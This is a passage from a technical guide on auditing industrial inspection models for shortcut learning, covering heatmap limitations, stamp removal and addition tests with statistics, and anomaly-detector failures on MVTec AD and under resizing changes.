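Some shortcut cues have no specific location for a heatmap to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues found that all four heatmap methods did poorly at showing a model's reliance on background blur, even when the viewer knew about the blur. In a factory, similar cues would be a different lamp, a softer lens or the surface tone of one bad lot.

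A heatmap can also highlight the right object but miss something else that influences the prediction. *Lost in Context* (2024) shows a photograph of a sofa where the saliency is on the sofa, but the surroundings push the model towards "lakeside" and "coast". Similarly, when a heatmap highlights a scratch in an inspection image, the surrounding fixture may still influence the prediction.

The absence of a mark can also be a cue. In the confounded cat-and-dog images, a missing watermark indicated "cat" as strongly as a present one indicated "dog". But on unmarked images, the area where the watermark would have been had a saliency ratio of about 1. A housing classifier that passes parts because they have no stamp might also produce unremarkable heatmaps.

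Adebayo and colleagues also looked at unmarked images, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps of models that relied on the tag differed considerably from those of normal models. But the difference didn't point to the tag, and an auditor usually has no normal copy of the model for comparison.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). With SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the model that relied on a planted mark, whether or not participants had been warned about such marks. People who saw only predictions gave the second model a 4. The heatmaps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only in the group that was warned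 and given a different tool, TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user names in advance.

These experiments are from 2022, and the debate has continued. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether an explanation method can detect unknown spurious correlations, and argues that some methods may be effective. In 2025, Hinns and Martens' segment tables revealed a planted watermark, but the watermark was named on their list. None of this work shows that a person can reliably use heatmaps alone to find an unnamed mark that an inspection model relies on.

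### What the corner-square experiment controls for

The planted white square in *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives a more favourable picture. The textbook compares an original network, trained on unaltered photographs, with a shortcut network whose automobile training images all had the square:

| | Accuracy, no square | Accuracy, square on every image | Grad-CAM peak in the corner, no square | Grad-CAM peak in the corner, square on every image |
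|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86.5% | 83.5% | not reported | 0% |
| Shortcut network | 63.0% | 98.0% | 92% | 100% |

The corner makes up 2.4% of the image, so a peak there on 92% of unmarked images is not a coincidence. In the original network, which serves as a control, the peak never fell on the square with either Grad-CAM or plain gradients, so a bright square doesn't automatically produce a peak. A mark can have twice the average saliency without containing the peak, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the cat-and-dog study. Counting peaks may therefore produce fewer false alarms than the saliency ratio, though one small experiment isn't enough to establish that.

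The controls don't rule out a fixed positional bias in the shortcut network. Training on the square may have given it a filter that also responds to the empty corner, for example because many networks pad the image border with zeros. Such a filter would make the heatmap highlight that corner in every image, whether or not the corner affected the prediction. There is also no figure for the original network on unmarked images, which leaves a similar but smaller gap in the controls.

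It would help to train a network with the square on half the images in each class, as in the balanced cat-and-dog images, and to test with the square in a different corner to see whether the heat moves with it. The most direct test would be to alter the empty corner of unmarked images and check whether the score changes. Training several networks would also help, since the textbook reports only one of each kind. According to its preface, an AI model wrote most of the book, but the code is public and anyone can rerun the experiment.

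Until someone does, the 92% shows only that Grad-CAM can expose a shortcut on images without the mark. It doesn't establish that a model has learned a shortcut whenever its heatmap highlights an empty corner.

### When the background is a legitimate cue

Even when a heatmap correctly shows that a model uses the background, that isn't always a fault. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) generated six sets of synthetic traffic-sign images with 82 kinds of sign. Three sets showed each sign in its likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, while the other three used random surroundings. They trained three network designs on each set and measured the share of positive saliency that fell on the sign.

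Networks trained with likely surroundings mostly had more saliency on the background than those trained with random surroundings, but the effect varied. With Grad-CAM and frontal views, likely surroundings lowered the share of saliency on the sign from 82% to 69% for one network, but unexpectedly raised it from 55% to 59% for a larger version of the same design. With Kernel SHAP, which hides random combinations of image blocks, the differences were at most three percentage points. About a third of the saliency of the two newer networks lay off the sign even when the surroundings were random. Some of that is probably spillover, since the blocks were 32 pixels wide.

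When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share of saliency on the sign rose by three to eight percentage points. They suggest that a network that must tell circles from triangles uses the background to find the sign's outline, so part of the background saliency did not come from the scenery. An inspection model that looks for chipped edges or missing lugs also needs the outline, so heat just outside the part may be appropriate.

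Using the surroundings slightly improved accuracy on images with likely surroundings and usually reduced it on images with random ones. The differences were all below 0.1 percentage points because every network was already above 99%. The experiment shows that using the background can be harmless, but it gives little evidence of how much this could help or hurt on a harder task.

In a plant, a model's reliance on the background is justified only if the link between background and label will last. If a fixture identifies the product variant, and the variants have different tolerances, the model may need to use the fixture. Relying on a watermark from one review station's export program is not justified, because the next software update could remove it.

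### How much a hot mark should change an auditor's mind

The value of a heatmap depends on how often the same heat would appear without a shortcut. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the housing classifier relies on the stamp. Suppose also that the chosen method highlights the stamp for 90% of models that rely on it and 80% of models that don't. These figures are invented, but the second is plausible for a prominent mark. After seeing heat on the stamp, the probability of reliance is

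$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.8}\approx33\%,$$

so the heatmap has changed almost nothing. If the method highlighted the stamp for only 10% of the models that don't rely on it, the probability would rise to 79%.

Two quick checks can roughly indicate which case applies. The auditor can run an edge filter over the same images and calculate the stamp's ratio from the result. If the model's heatmaps give no higher ratio, they may show little more than sharp print. The auditor can also compute heatmaps for a model that cannot have learned the link, such as one trained only on the line camera's unstamped images. Equal heat on the stamp in both models is a reason to doubt the heatmaps, though a stamp that is new to a model can attract extra heat, as happened with the cat-and-dog networks.

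The overlay justifies proposing a specific hypothesis, such as "the stamp raises the 'defective' score enough to reject good housings". If this is true, erasing the stamp from one image should lower its score, and pasting the stamp onto another should raise that image's score. Testing this may show that the hypothesis is false.

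## Testing reliance by removing and adding the mark

In the removal test, the auditor erases the mark from images that have it. In the addition test, the auditor pastes it onto images that lack it. If these edits change the predictions and equally large edits that don't involve the mark do not, the model relies on the mark. Lapuschkin and colleagues used both tests to confirm that a classifier relied on the watermark in horse images. Both tests need only the model's output, so they also work on a vendor's closed model.

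### The procedure

The auditor should edit held-out or production images, because the model may have memorised its training images. The steps are:

1. Cut the mark out of several images at full resolution, including any transparency and soft edges.
2. Erase the mark from defective images. Fill the hole with the same corner of an unstamped image from the same camera, or by inpainting, in which a program fills the hole to match its surroundings.
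3. Paste the mark onto good images, in its usual place. If the model distinguishes several kinds of defect, paste it onto the other kinds too, since a stamp that accompanied scratches may turn a dent into a "scratch".
4. Paste the mark in other positions. If only the usual corner has an effect, a software update that moves the stamp will change the model's behaviour.
5. Repeat the edits with a neutral patch of equal size. For erasing, this means refilling an equally large area that never had a mark. For pasting, it means a plain or scrambled patch with the stamp's brightness and contrast.
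6. Compare the score and the verdict for each image before and after the edit.

If the mark accompanies good parts, as an "inspected" sticker might, the roles of the two classes are reversed. Pasting the sticker onto defective parts then tests for the more dangerous error.

The comparison in step 6 gives one number per image. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the importance of an image component $S$ as

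$$g_S=f(x)-f(x\setminus S),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the original image and $f(x\setminus S)$ is its output after someone has altered the component. They caution that removing something from a natural image means replacing it with an estimate, which can introduce artefacts. Software stamps can be an exception. If the export program can save the same picture with the stamp on and off, both edits are perfect, so an auditor should ask for this before opening an image editor.

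### What each test shows

The removal test shows whether the model needs the mark to make its prediction, and the addition test shows whether the mark is enough to produce that prediction. A model can show reliance on the mark in one test but not in the other.

The invented housing classifier fails both tests. It flags all 180 stamped defective housings in the held-out set. After the auditor erases the stamps, only the defect cue is left, so the classifier passes 54 of the 180 as good, and recall falls from 97% to 70%. In the addition test, the auditor pastes the stamp onto the 1,782 unstamped good housings. The classifier rejected about 36 of these before the stamp was added and rejects all of them afterward.

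| Share of housings flagged | Stamp present | Stamp absent |
|---|---|---|
| Defect present | 100% | 70% |
| Defect absent | 100% | 2% |

The removal test compares the two figures in the top row, and the addition test compares those in the bottom row. Removing the stamp changes only 30% of the verdicts on stamped defective housings, although the stamp alone is enough for the model to flag all of them. That percentage depends mostly on how well the model detects cracks without the stamp. If it detected every crack, removing the stamp would change none of these verdicts, but the model would still reject every stamped good housing.

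A third edit shows this on the defective images themselves by erasing the crack and leaving the stamp. The housing classifier would still flag every housing edited this way. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) includes a similar edit for everyday photographs, which paints out the object the model should recognise and keeps the one that tends to accompany it.

Adebayo and colleagues turned the addition test into a score. For a mark that accompanies class $j$, it is

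$$P\big(\text{model predicts } j \text{ with the mark added}\;\big|\;\text{it did not predict } j \text{ before}\big),$$

calculated on images without the mark. The housing classifier's score for the stamp is 100%. Images that the model already assigns to class $j$ don't count, because adding the mark couldn't move them there.

### The batch stamp on steel images

Group 8's experiment with a planted batch stamp shows why an auditor needs both tests. The experiment was a student project for an MIT Professional Education course in July 2026 and was not peer reviewed. The students trained a small network on NEU-DET, a collection of steel-surface images with six kinds of defect, after adding an artificial stamp to the corner of every image of scratches.

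| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Scratches recognised (stamp erased) | 100% | 100% |
| Other defects called scratches (stamp added) | 0% | 15.6% |

An auditor who ran only the removal test would have cleared this model, because the network had learned to recognise both the stamp and real scratches, even though the stamp alone identified every scratch image in training. Hinns and Martens describe the same kind of learning in their horse-and-zebra networks. With a watermark on a quarter of the zebra training images, accuracy on clean and watermarked test images differed by only 3.6 points.

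Group 8's heatmaps also highlighted the stamp, with a saliency ratio of about 21. This seems inconsistent with the project page, which lists the heatmap among the checks that cannot reveal the problem.

The experiment lacks two controls. Group 8 compared stamped images with unstamped ones but reported no test with a neutral patch, so any crude patch might have caused some of the 15.6%. They also didn't report how the network trained without stamps responds to a stamp. This second control also matters for the saliency ratio because Clark and colleagues found that a prominent watermark is highlighted in saliency maps even for networks that never learned to use it. At 15.6%, the network falls between the cut-offs that Adebayo and colleagues set for normal models (10%) and reliant ones (85%).

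The students also ran a deletion test on unaltered images with their ordinary classifier, and the result depended on how they had split the data. In the final version, replacing the 30% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.898, while replacing random pixels lowered it by only 0.016. In an earlier version, the drops were 0.546 for the top-ranked pixels and 0.718 for random ones, so the heatmap did worse than chance. That version used 85% of the images for training and 15% for everything else. The final version used a 70/10/10/10 split, which kept the test images out of every training decision. Group 8 then trained three networks under each split. The heatmap failed the test on all three networks from the old split and passed on all three from the new split.

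Group 8 reports that the random baseline changed and the heatmap's result didn't, but in the figures above both changed, the baseline by about twice as much. The networks may have differed in how well they tolerate scattered replaced pixels, but six training runs are too few to tell. In an audit, a passed deletion test therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested and has to be repeated after retraining.

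### Both tests on a real mark

The most thorough example with a mark that was already in the data comes from dermatology. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG16 network on a public collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured calibration patches appear beside 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. The patches accompany the harmless class, like the "inspected" sticker.

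Erasing the patches from benign images by inpainting moved the score towards "malignant" in 99.7% of cases and changed the classification in 21.1%. Pasting patches onto 361 malignant images reduced the share that the network recognised as malignant from 88.6% to 19.1%. The addition test shows that a patch beside a melanoma would usually lead the network to miss it, whereas the removal test alone would have suggested a moderate problem with false alarms.

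Nauta and colleagues ran three controls, and an inspection audit could copy all of them:

- They inpainted random areas near the edges of images that had no patch. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the network finds, fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%, so inpainting as such did little.
- They inpainted the area that each pasted patch had covered. The scores stayed close to those of the original images, so the patches had not worked by hiding something important.
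- They pasted patches onto the same malignant images for a second network, trained after they had erased every patch from the training set. That network could not have learned the link, yet 33.5% of its verdicts changed to "benign".

The last result suggests that the addition test alone can overstate a shortcut's effect. The first network's figure was 69.5%, but the second network, which had no shortcut to follow, still had nearly half as many changes. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the patches were too unlike anything in the second network's training images for its predictions to be reliable. A fair estimate of the shortcut's effect is closer to the 36-point difference between the networks than to the full 69.5%.

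The random inpainting also happened to erase ruler markings in a few images, and the "malignant" score dropped. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in this collection, so they may be a second mark the model relies on.

### Edits that mislead

A bad erasure usually makes the model look less reliant on the stamp than it is. If a flat rectangle remains where the stamp was, the model may respond to it as it did to the stamp, or the rectangle may look like damage on a metal surface. Either way, the verdict stays "defective", and the auditor concludes that the model doesn't rely on the stamp.

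Masks that are too tight cause similar trouble. Nauta and colleagues found that their masks sometimes left a rim of the coloured patch, which an inpainting program might use to reconstruct the patch instead of removing it, so they enlarged the masks before inpainting. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* fills the object's bounding box with grey, which removes every trace of the object but leaves a conspicuous box. Hinns and Martens warn that simple edits such as blurring often work poorly with large modern image models.

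Generative editors can slightly alter the whole picture, including parts the auditor wanted to keep. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for this with a "no-op" edit, which gives the editor the same image and an instruction to preserve its content. On 500 images, removing an object shifted the model's answer probabilities by about 0.06 more than the no-op edit did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval was 0.04 to 0.08, so editing traces alone did not explain the shift. An auditor using such an editor on housings should run the no-op edit on the same images.

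Pasted marks can change predictions because they look strange, as the second skin-lesion network suggests, or fail to change them because they don't look enough like the real mark. It helps to paste at full resolution, before the usual resizing and compression, and to try several versions. Winkler, Sies and Fink superimposed various scale bars on skin-lesion images and found that four of them lowered a network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it classifies correctly, to between 0% and 43.9%. Only two bars significantly worsened the network's ranking of the lesions, as measured by the AUROC. At least two of the four therefore pushed many harmless lesions over the threshold without significantly worsening the ranking, which is a reason to record scores as well as verdicts.

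A program can also draw the mark. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add suspicious features, such as graffiti for "freight car" or a label for "hard disc", to existing photographs. The result can look more natural than a pasted patch. But the underlying method is designed to change the classifier's prediction, so a changed prediction is weaker evidence of reliance on the mark than it would be after pasting a patch without using the classifier.

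For stickers and chalk rings, the best edit is physical. An engineer can photograph a good housing, apply the sticker without moving the part, and photograph it again. Dermatologists similarly photographed the same lesions with and without surgical ink. Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the ink raised a neural network's melanoma scores and false-positive rate.

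### Are the changes more than chance?

Suppose the auditor pastes the stamp onto 21 good housings and a neutral patch onto the same 21. The model rejects seven housings only with the stamp and one only with the neutral patch. For the other 13, it gives the same verdict both times. McNemar's test suits these results because it accounts for each housing appearing twice, which an ordinary comparison of two percentages ignores. The test considers only the eight housings where the verdicts differ. If the stamp were no more likely to cause a rejection than the neutral patch, each of these eight would be equally likely to be rejected with either one.

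With $b$ differences in one direction, $c$ in the other and $n=b+c$, the exact two-sided p-value for $b\neq c$ is

$$p_{\text{exact}}=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^{n}}.$$

For seven against one, this is $2(1+8)/256=0.070$. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, who work through the same counts from a medical study, recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split:

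$$p_{\text{mid}}=p_{\text{exact}}-\binom{n}{b}\frac{1}{2^{n}}=0.070-\frac{8}{256}=0.039.$$

The p-values from the two versions fall on opposite sides of the usual 5% limit. Fagerland and colleagues compared the tests in 9,595 scenarios without a real difference. The exact test's false alarm rate was at most 3.7%, so it is stricter than its nominal 5% level and misses more real effects. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. When all the changes go one way, five are enough for significance with the mid-p test and six with the exact test.

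For scores, a paired randomisation test serves the same purpose. It repeatedly gives each image's score difference a random sign and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

Both tests assume the images are independent, so 21 photographs of one housing don't count as 21 housings. An auditor who tries 20 marks should expect about one false alarm at the 5% significance level. Significance doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the report should also state the share of verdicts that changed.

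Auditors can read too much into small counts when they break results down by watermark position. In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), Hinns and Martens erased watermarks by inpainting, which changed the prediction for 24.5% of the images with a detected watermark. They report a slight skew towards the left of the image, with 29.6% bottom left, 25.9% top left and 22.2% in each right-hand corner. These percentages add up to 100 after rounding and fit counts of 8, 7, 6 and 6. If those are the counts, 15 images were on the left and 12 on the right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

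If no verdict changes, the result still leaves room for a real effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the upper limit for the true rate after $n$ cases without an event, at 95% confidence, as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Images tested, no changes | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

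If the stamp test changes none of $n$ predictions, the 95% upper bound on the share that depend on the stamp is about $3/n$. Group 8's ordinary classifier had 180 test images in six classes. If the stamp test used a set of that size with equal classes, it measured the unchanged recall on about 30 scratches, and the classifier could still depend on the stamp for up to one scratch in ten.

### Combining the overlay with the two tests

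In the table below, "yes" under removal or addition means the edit changed clearly more predictions than the neutral patch did. "No" means it didn't, in a sample large enough to rule out an effect that would matter to the plant.

| Overlay hot on the mark? | Removal changes predictions? | Addition changes predictions? | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model relies on the mark | Treat it as a shortcut and repair it |
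| Yes | No | Yes | The mark is enough, but the model also recognises the defect, as with the batch stamp | Treat it as a shortcut; compare with a model that never saw the mark |
| Yes | Yes | No | The mark works only in combination with something else, or the pasted copy is unconvincing | Try a real mark, and check whether the model uses it to correct another feature |
| Yes | No | No | The mark is prominent, and the heatmap overstates its effect | Report the upper limit on the effect and look at other regions |
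| No | Yes | Yes | The model relies on the mark, and the heatmap missed it | Treat it as a shortcut, and don't use this heatmap method to clear other marks |
| No | No | Yes | The mark is enough but rarely decisive on existing images, or the model is reacting to something unfamiliar | Compare with a model that never saw the mark |
| No | Yes | No | The erasure probably damaged the image or removed something else | Improve the fill and repeat the removal test |
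| No | No | No | There is no sign that the model uses this mark | Record the sample size and test the next suspect |

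## Checking anomaly detectors and pretrained image features

An anomaly detector trains only on good parts, so it can't learn to associate a mark with a "defective" label. It can still classify a part correctly for the wrong reason, because it scores any difference from the good parts, not just damage. How much each difference affects the score depends on the detector's distance measure and, in many detectors, on image features from a network pretrained for another purpose.

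### How a distance can mislead

Suppose the factory in the invented housing example builds a simple detector from unstamped good housings. For each new image, the detector finds the most similar training image and adds up the squared brightness differences over all one million pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Camera noise makes every pixel differ by about 0.05, while a scratch or a stamp changes its pixels by 0.5:

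| Source of difference | Pixels | Squared difference per pixel | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 2,500 |
| Scratch | 600 | 0.25 | 150 |
| Stamp | 20,000 | 0.25 | 5,000 |

Without the stamp, a good housing scores 2,500 and a scratched one 2,650, so a threshold of 2,575 separates them. A stamped housing scores about 7,500 whether or not it is damaged. Because 90% of the defective housings and only 1% of the good ones have the stamp, the detector would do well in a test even if it didn't respond to scratches.

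The addition test is harder to interpret for an anomaly detector than for a classifier. A detector is supposed to flag unfamiliar objects, so a high score for a good housing with a pasted stamp may be the desired result. The removal test is more useful because the score should stay above the threshold when the auditor erases the stamp from a defective housing.

Camera noise causes a less visible problem. The scratch contributes only 6% of a scratched housing's score, but each of its pixels contributes 100 times as much as a pixel of sound metal. A heatmap would therefore show a bright scratch on a dark background, with a saliency ratio of 94. If a better camera halved the noise, the noise would contribute 625 to the score, and a scratched housing would score 775. If the threshold stayed at 2,575, the detector would pass every scratched housing.

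### Three detectors on MVTec AD

Most research on this problem uses MVTec AD, the set of product photographs on which Jia and colleagues tested their saliency methods. It has 15 categories, ten of objects such as bottles and screws and five of textures such as wood and leather. The training images show only good items, while the test images also include defective ones, with an outline of each defect so researchers can compare heatmaps with the actual damage.

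Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, trained three kinds of detector on each category and computed heatmaps with a form of LRP. Each kind went wrong in its own way:

- Kernel density estimation (KDE) compares the pixels of a new image with those of every training image. In images with many pixels, these distances are all similar, and the score is roughly the squared distance to the average training image, $\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2$, plus a constant. Every wooden board differs from the average along its grain, and on a board with small holes the grain dominated the heatmap.
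- An autoencoder compresses an image and reconstructs it, and its score is the reconstruction error. On a bottle photographed from above, it reconstructed a large contamination in the centre more easily than some harmless fine detail near the edge, so the heat was at the edge.
- A deep one-class model measures distance between image features, here from the pretrained network VGG-16. Such features amplify some patterns and suppress others. On an open zipper, the heat lay mostly where the fabric met the white background and much less on the opening.

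Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the structure of the detectors, so more photographs of good items would not necessarily help. Their experiments with altered handwritten digits show the effect of such a weakness. All three detectors had an AUROC of 100% on digits with inverted stripes along the sides, where the deep one-class model responded to the stripes' edges. On digits with changed brightness, the same model's AUROC was 13.7%, far worse than guessing. A perfect score on one kind of defect may therefore be no guide to performance on another.

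They subtracted the heatmap's similarity to the defect outline from the AUROC to find suspicious categories, and called the difference the Clever Hans score. KDE on wood had an AUROC of 94.7% and a similarity of about 32%, for a score of 62.6. The highest score was 76.0, for the deep one-class model on toothbrushes. Like other comparisons with a defect outline, this measure penalises coarse heatmaps. A detector with an AUROC of 100% would score 50 if its heatmaps covered the defect but were spread evenly over four times its area. An auditor can use the score to decide which products to examine first, but not as proof of a shortcut.

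Another problem with all these heatmaps is that they divide up the entire anomaly score, including the portion that good parts also have. In the housing example, camera noise makes up 94% of a scratched housing's score, but it doesn't affect the verdict as long as it stays constant. Subtracting the average heatmap of good parts from each defective part's heatmap gives a better idea of what separates the two.

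### Wood grain in place of the stain

The wood category is an example of this difficulty. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), Ruff and colleagues compared nine detectors on it, and KDE did best despite using only raw pixels. But for a board with a liquid stain, its heatmap highlighted the vertical grain instead of the stain. They concluded that the grain must have happened to correlate with the defects in the test set.

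They inferred this correlation from the heatmaps and the high AUROC, without measuring how the grain differed between good and defective boards. As a repair, they changed the distance measure to blur the images horizontally first, which weakens vertical stripes. The AUROC fell from 94.7% to 87%, and the heatmaps' similarity to the defect outlines rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.38. If the grain had been noise, weakening it should have raised the AUROC. The fall suggests that the grain had been helping the detector, unless the blur also weakened some narrow defects.

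A later experiment with a similar detector makes this less certain. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* reports that blurring images of the same category in both directions raised the F1 score from 0.93 to 0.95. The two experiments used different blurs and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. The grain clearly contributed to the anomaly scores, but its effect on the verdicts remains uncertain.

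### The horse watermark in a one-class detector

In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski and colleagues describe FCDD, a detector that produces its own heatmap. Its network outputs a small grid of positive numbers, one for each region of the image, and their sum is the anomaly score. Training lowers the sum for normal images and raises it for examples of anomalies. FCDD doesn't need a separate saliency method, which could distort the result, but its heatmap can still be blurred. When the researchers widened the area that each grid cell depends on from 53 to 243 pixels, the pixel-level AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 0.88 to 0.75.

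One test of FCDD used ImageNet photographs as the normal images and the horse photographs with the copyright tag as the anomalies, so a sound detector should have highlighted the horses. In some photographs, the heat was instead concentrated on the tag in the lower left corner, and in others on hurdles and fences.

This detector's training set included horse photographs labeled "anomalous" as well as normal images, so in that respect it was more like a classifier. The same could happen at a plant that adds images of its first few defective parts to a detector's training set. If they all came from the review station, the detector could learn the stamp from them.

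Adding a few labelled defects to the training data can nevertheless improve localization. On MVTec AD, one example of each defect type (three to eight images per product) raised FCDD's average pixel-level AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96. Liznerski and colleagues also trained this version on the defect outlines. That should give some protection against marks such as stamps, because the training lowers the scores of all pixels outside the outlines.

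### The resizing test

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, the preprint of the chest X-ray paper, has the most detailed experiment on inspection images. All the figures below come from the preprint. The abstract of the journal version by Kauffmann and colleagues also reports a significant loss of performance on industrial inspection data, but gives no numbers.

The researchers built a detector called D2Neighbors, which works much like the invented housing detector. For an image $x$ and training images $u_1,\dots,u_N$, its score is

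$$o(x)=-\frac1\gamma\ln\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\gamma\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}\Big),$$

a soft minimum, in which the nearest training images count most. The constant $\gamma$ controls how many of them matter. D2Neighbors had an F1 score of about 0.9 or higher in five categories (bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood), and the researchers continued with those.

LRP first divides the score among the training images, giving the nearest ones the largest shares. It then divides each share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences. The heatmaps were hottest mainly on the real defects, but a noticeable part of the score was spread thinly over the background.

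To find the source of this remainder, the researchers also divided the score by spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe differences between neighbouring pixels. The discrete cosine transform converts an image into frequencies without changing the sum of squares. For example, if two neighbouring pixels differ from the training image by 3 and 1, the sum of squares is $3^2+1^2=10$. The low-frequency part is $(3+1)^2/2=8$ and the high-frequency part is $(3-1)^2/2=2$. If the differences are pure noise of 1 and −1, the low-frequency part is 0 and the high-frequency part is 2.

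The defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies, and the remaining background came mostly from high ones. High-frequency heatmaps highlighted wood stripes, specks on pills, toothbrush bristles and printing on capsules, none of which normally indicates a defect.

The researchers then changed how the software shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps about one pixel in 21 from a photograph 1,024 pixels wide and discards the rest. The new method uses antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels and removes much of the fine noise. The images looked better, but D2Neighbors missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

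They repeated the test with variants of D2Neighbors that use the absolute difference or its fourth power instead of its square. They also tested PatchCore, a more advanced detector that stores features of small image patches from a pretrained network. For each patch of a new image, PatchCore finds the distance to the most similar stored patch, and the largest of these distances is the anomaly score.

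| F1 score, average of five categories | Original resizing | Antialiased resizing | With blur, original resizing | With blur, antialiased resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute difference | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, square | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth power | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Higher powers give more weight to a few large differences than to many small ones. In the housing example, the scratch would contribute 0.6% of the score with absolute differences, 6% with squares and 86% with fourth powers. The real detectors followed the same order, but there was still a loss of 0.08 with fourth powers.

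The averages hide large differences between products. With squares, the F1 score for wood fell from 0.93 to 0.67, while for pills it fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. Most of PatchCore's loss came from toothbrushes, where its score fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Its average across the other four categories fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. The preprint suggests that antialiasing made the thin bent bristles too faint for the pretrained features to capture.

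### Why the defects went undetected

D2Neighbors missed more defects because its scores fell for every image, good or defective, once the noise was gone. The same thing happens to the housing detector when a better camera halves the noise. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, points out that more noise can also cause trouble.

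The housing detector would recover fully if the plant set a new threshold, because scratched housings still score higher than good ones. Its AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it would stay perfect even while the detector passed every scratched housing. For the MVTec detectors, the F1 scores don't show how much of the loss a new threshold would have recovered.

The plant could not have spotted the problem from an ordinary overlay, since D2Neighbors highlighted the defects. An auditor should therefore also report how much of the total score lies outside the defect outline. A more direct check is to process a sample of images with a different resizing method, a slight blur or some added noise, keep the threshold fixed and count the verdicts that change. In production, the median score of good parts is worth tracking. A sudden fall, which can be noticed without labeling any images, suggests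 that the threshold is now too high.

The experiment only simulated a change after deployment, but the change is realistic. The two resizing methods came from the widely used libraries OpenCV and Pillow, so a programmer could switch between them without expecting any effect on inspection. There is also some evidence from real parts that image quality matters. *From Lab to Factory* (Hönel and Nordqvist, 2025) reports that most detectors of this type perform poorly on low-quality images of forged metal parts. It also warns that AUROC can be misleading in practice.

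The blur in the table is a layer that smooths each image over an 11-by-11-pixel window before the detector processes it. The researchers added it before training, so it smoothed training and test images alike. It restored D2Neighbors to 0.93 and PatchCore to 0.96, and also improved PatchCore on the original images. But the window spans about 5% of the image width, or roughly 50 pixels on a full-size housing image, so the blur could erase a scratch 2 pixels wide. A plant should test the blur on the finest defects it needs to find.

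### Printed logos and CLIP features

PatchCore's trouble with the toothbrushes suggests that pretrained features can suppress a defect, but they can also amplify a mark. CLIP, a widely used source of image features, learned from image-caption pairs on the internet to give each image and its caption similar features. Text in an image often helps match it with its caption, so this training favours features that respond to text. The chest X-ray classifier that relied on text annotations used features from a version of CLIP.

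*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* examined pretrained image features with BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why two images have similar features. For each feature, BiLRP computes an LRP heatmap for both images and multiplies the two, which links regions of one image to regions of the other. It needs no class labels or finished classifier, so an auditor can use it before anyone builds an inspection model. For two photographs of garbage trucks, it linked the printed logos in the lower left corners.

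The researchers then trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, using features from CLIP and three other networks. They tested the classifiers on 400 photographs, first unaltered and then with a similar logo pasted onto every one:

| Source of the features | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, logo on every photograph |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
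| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% |

CLIP fell from first to second of the four networks on the truck photographs. Its errors rose from 60 to 78, and 55% of the 78 were other trucks that the classifier called garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% of the other networks' errors. The other networks' accuracy barely changed, so the logo was probably not covering anything important.

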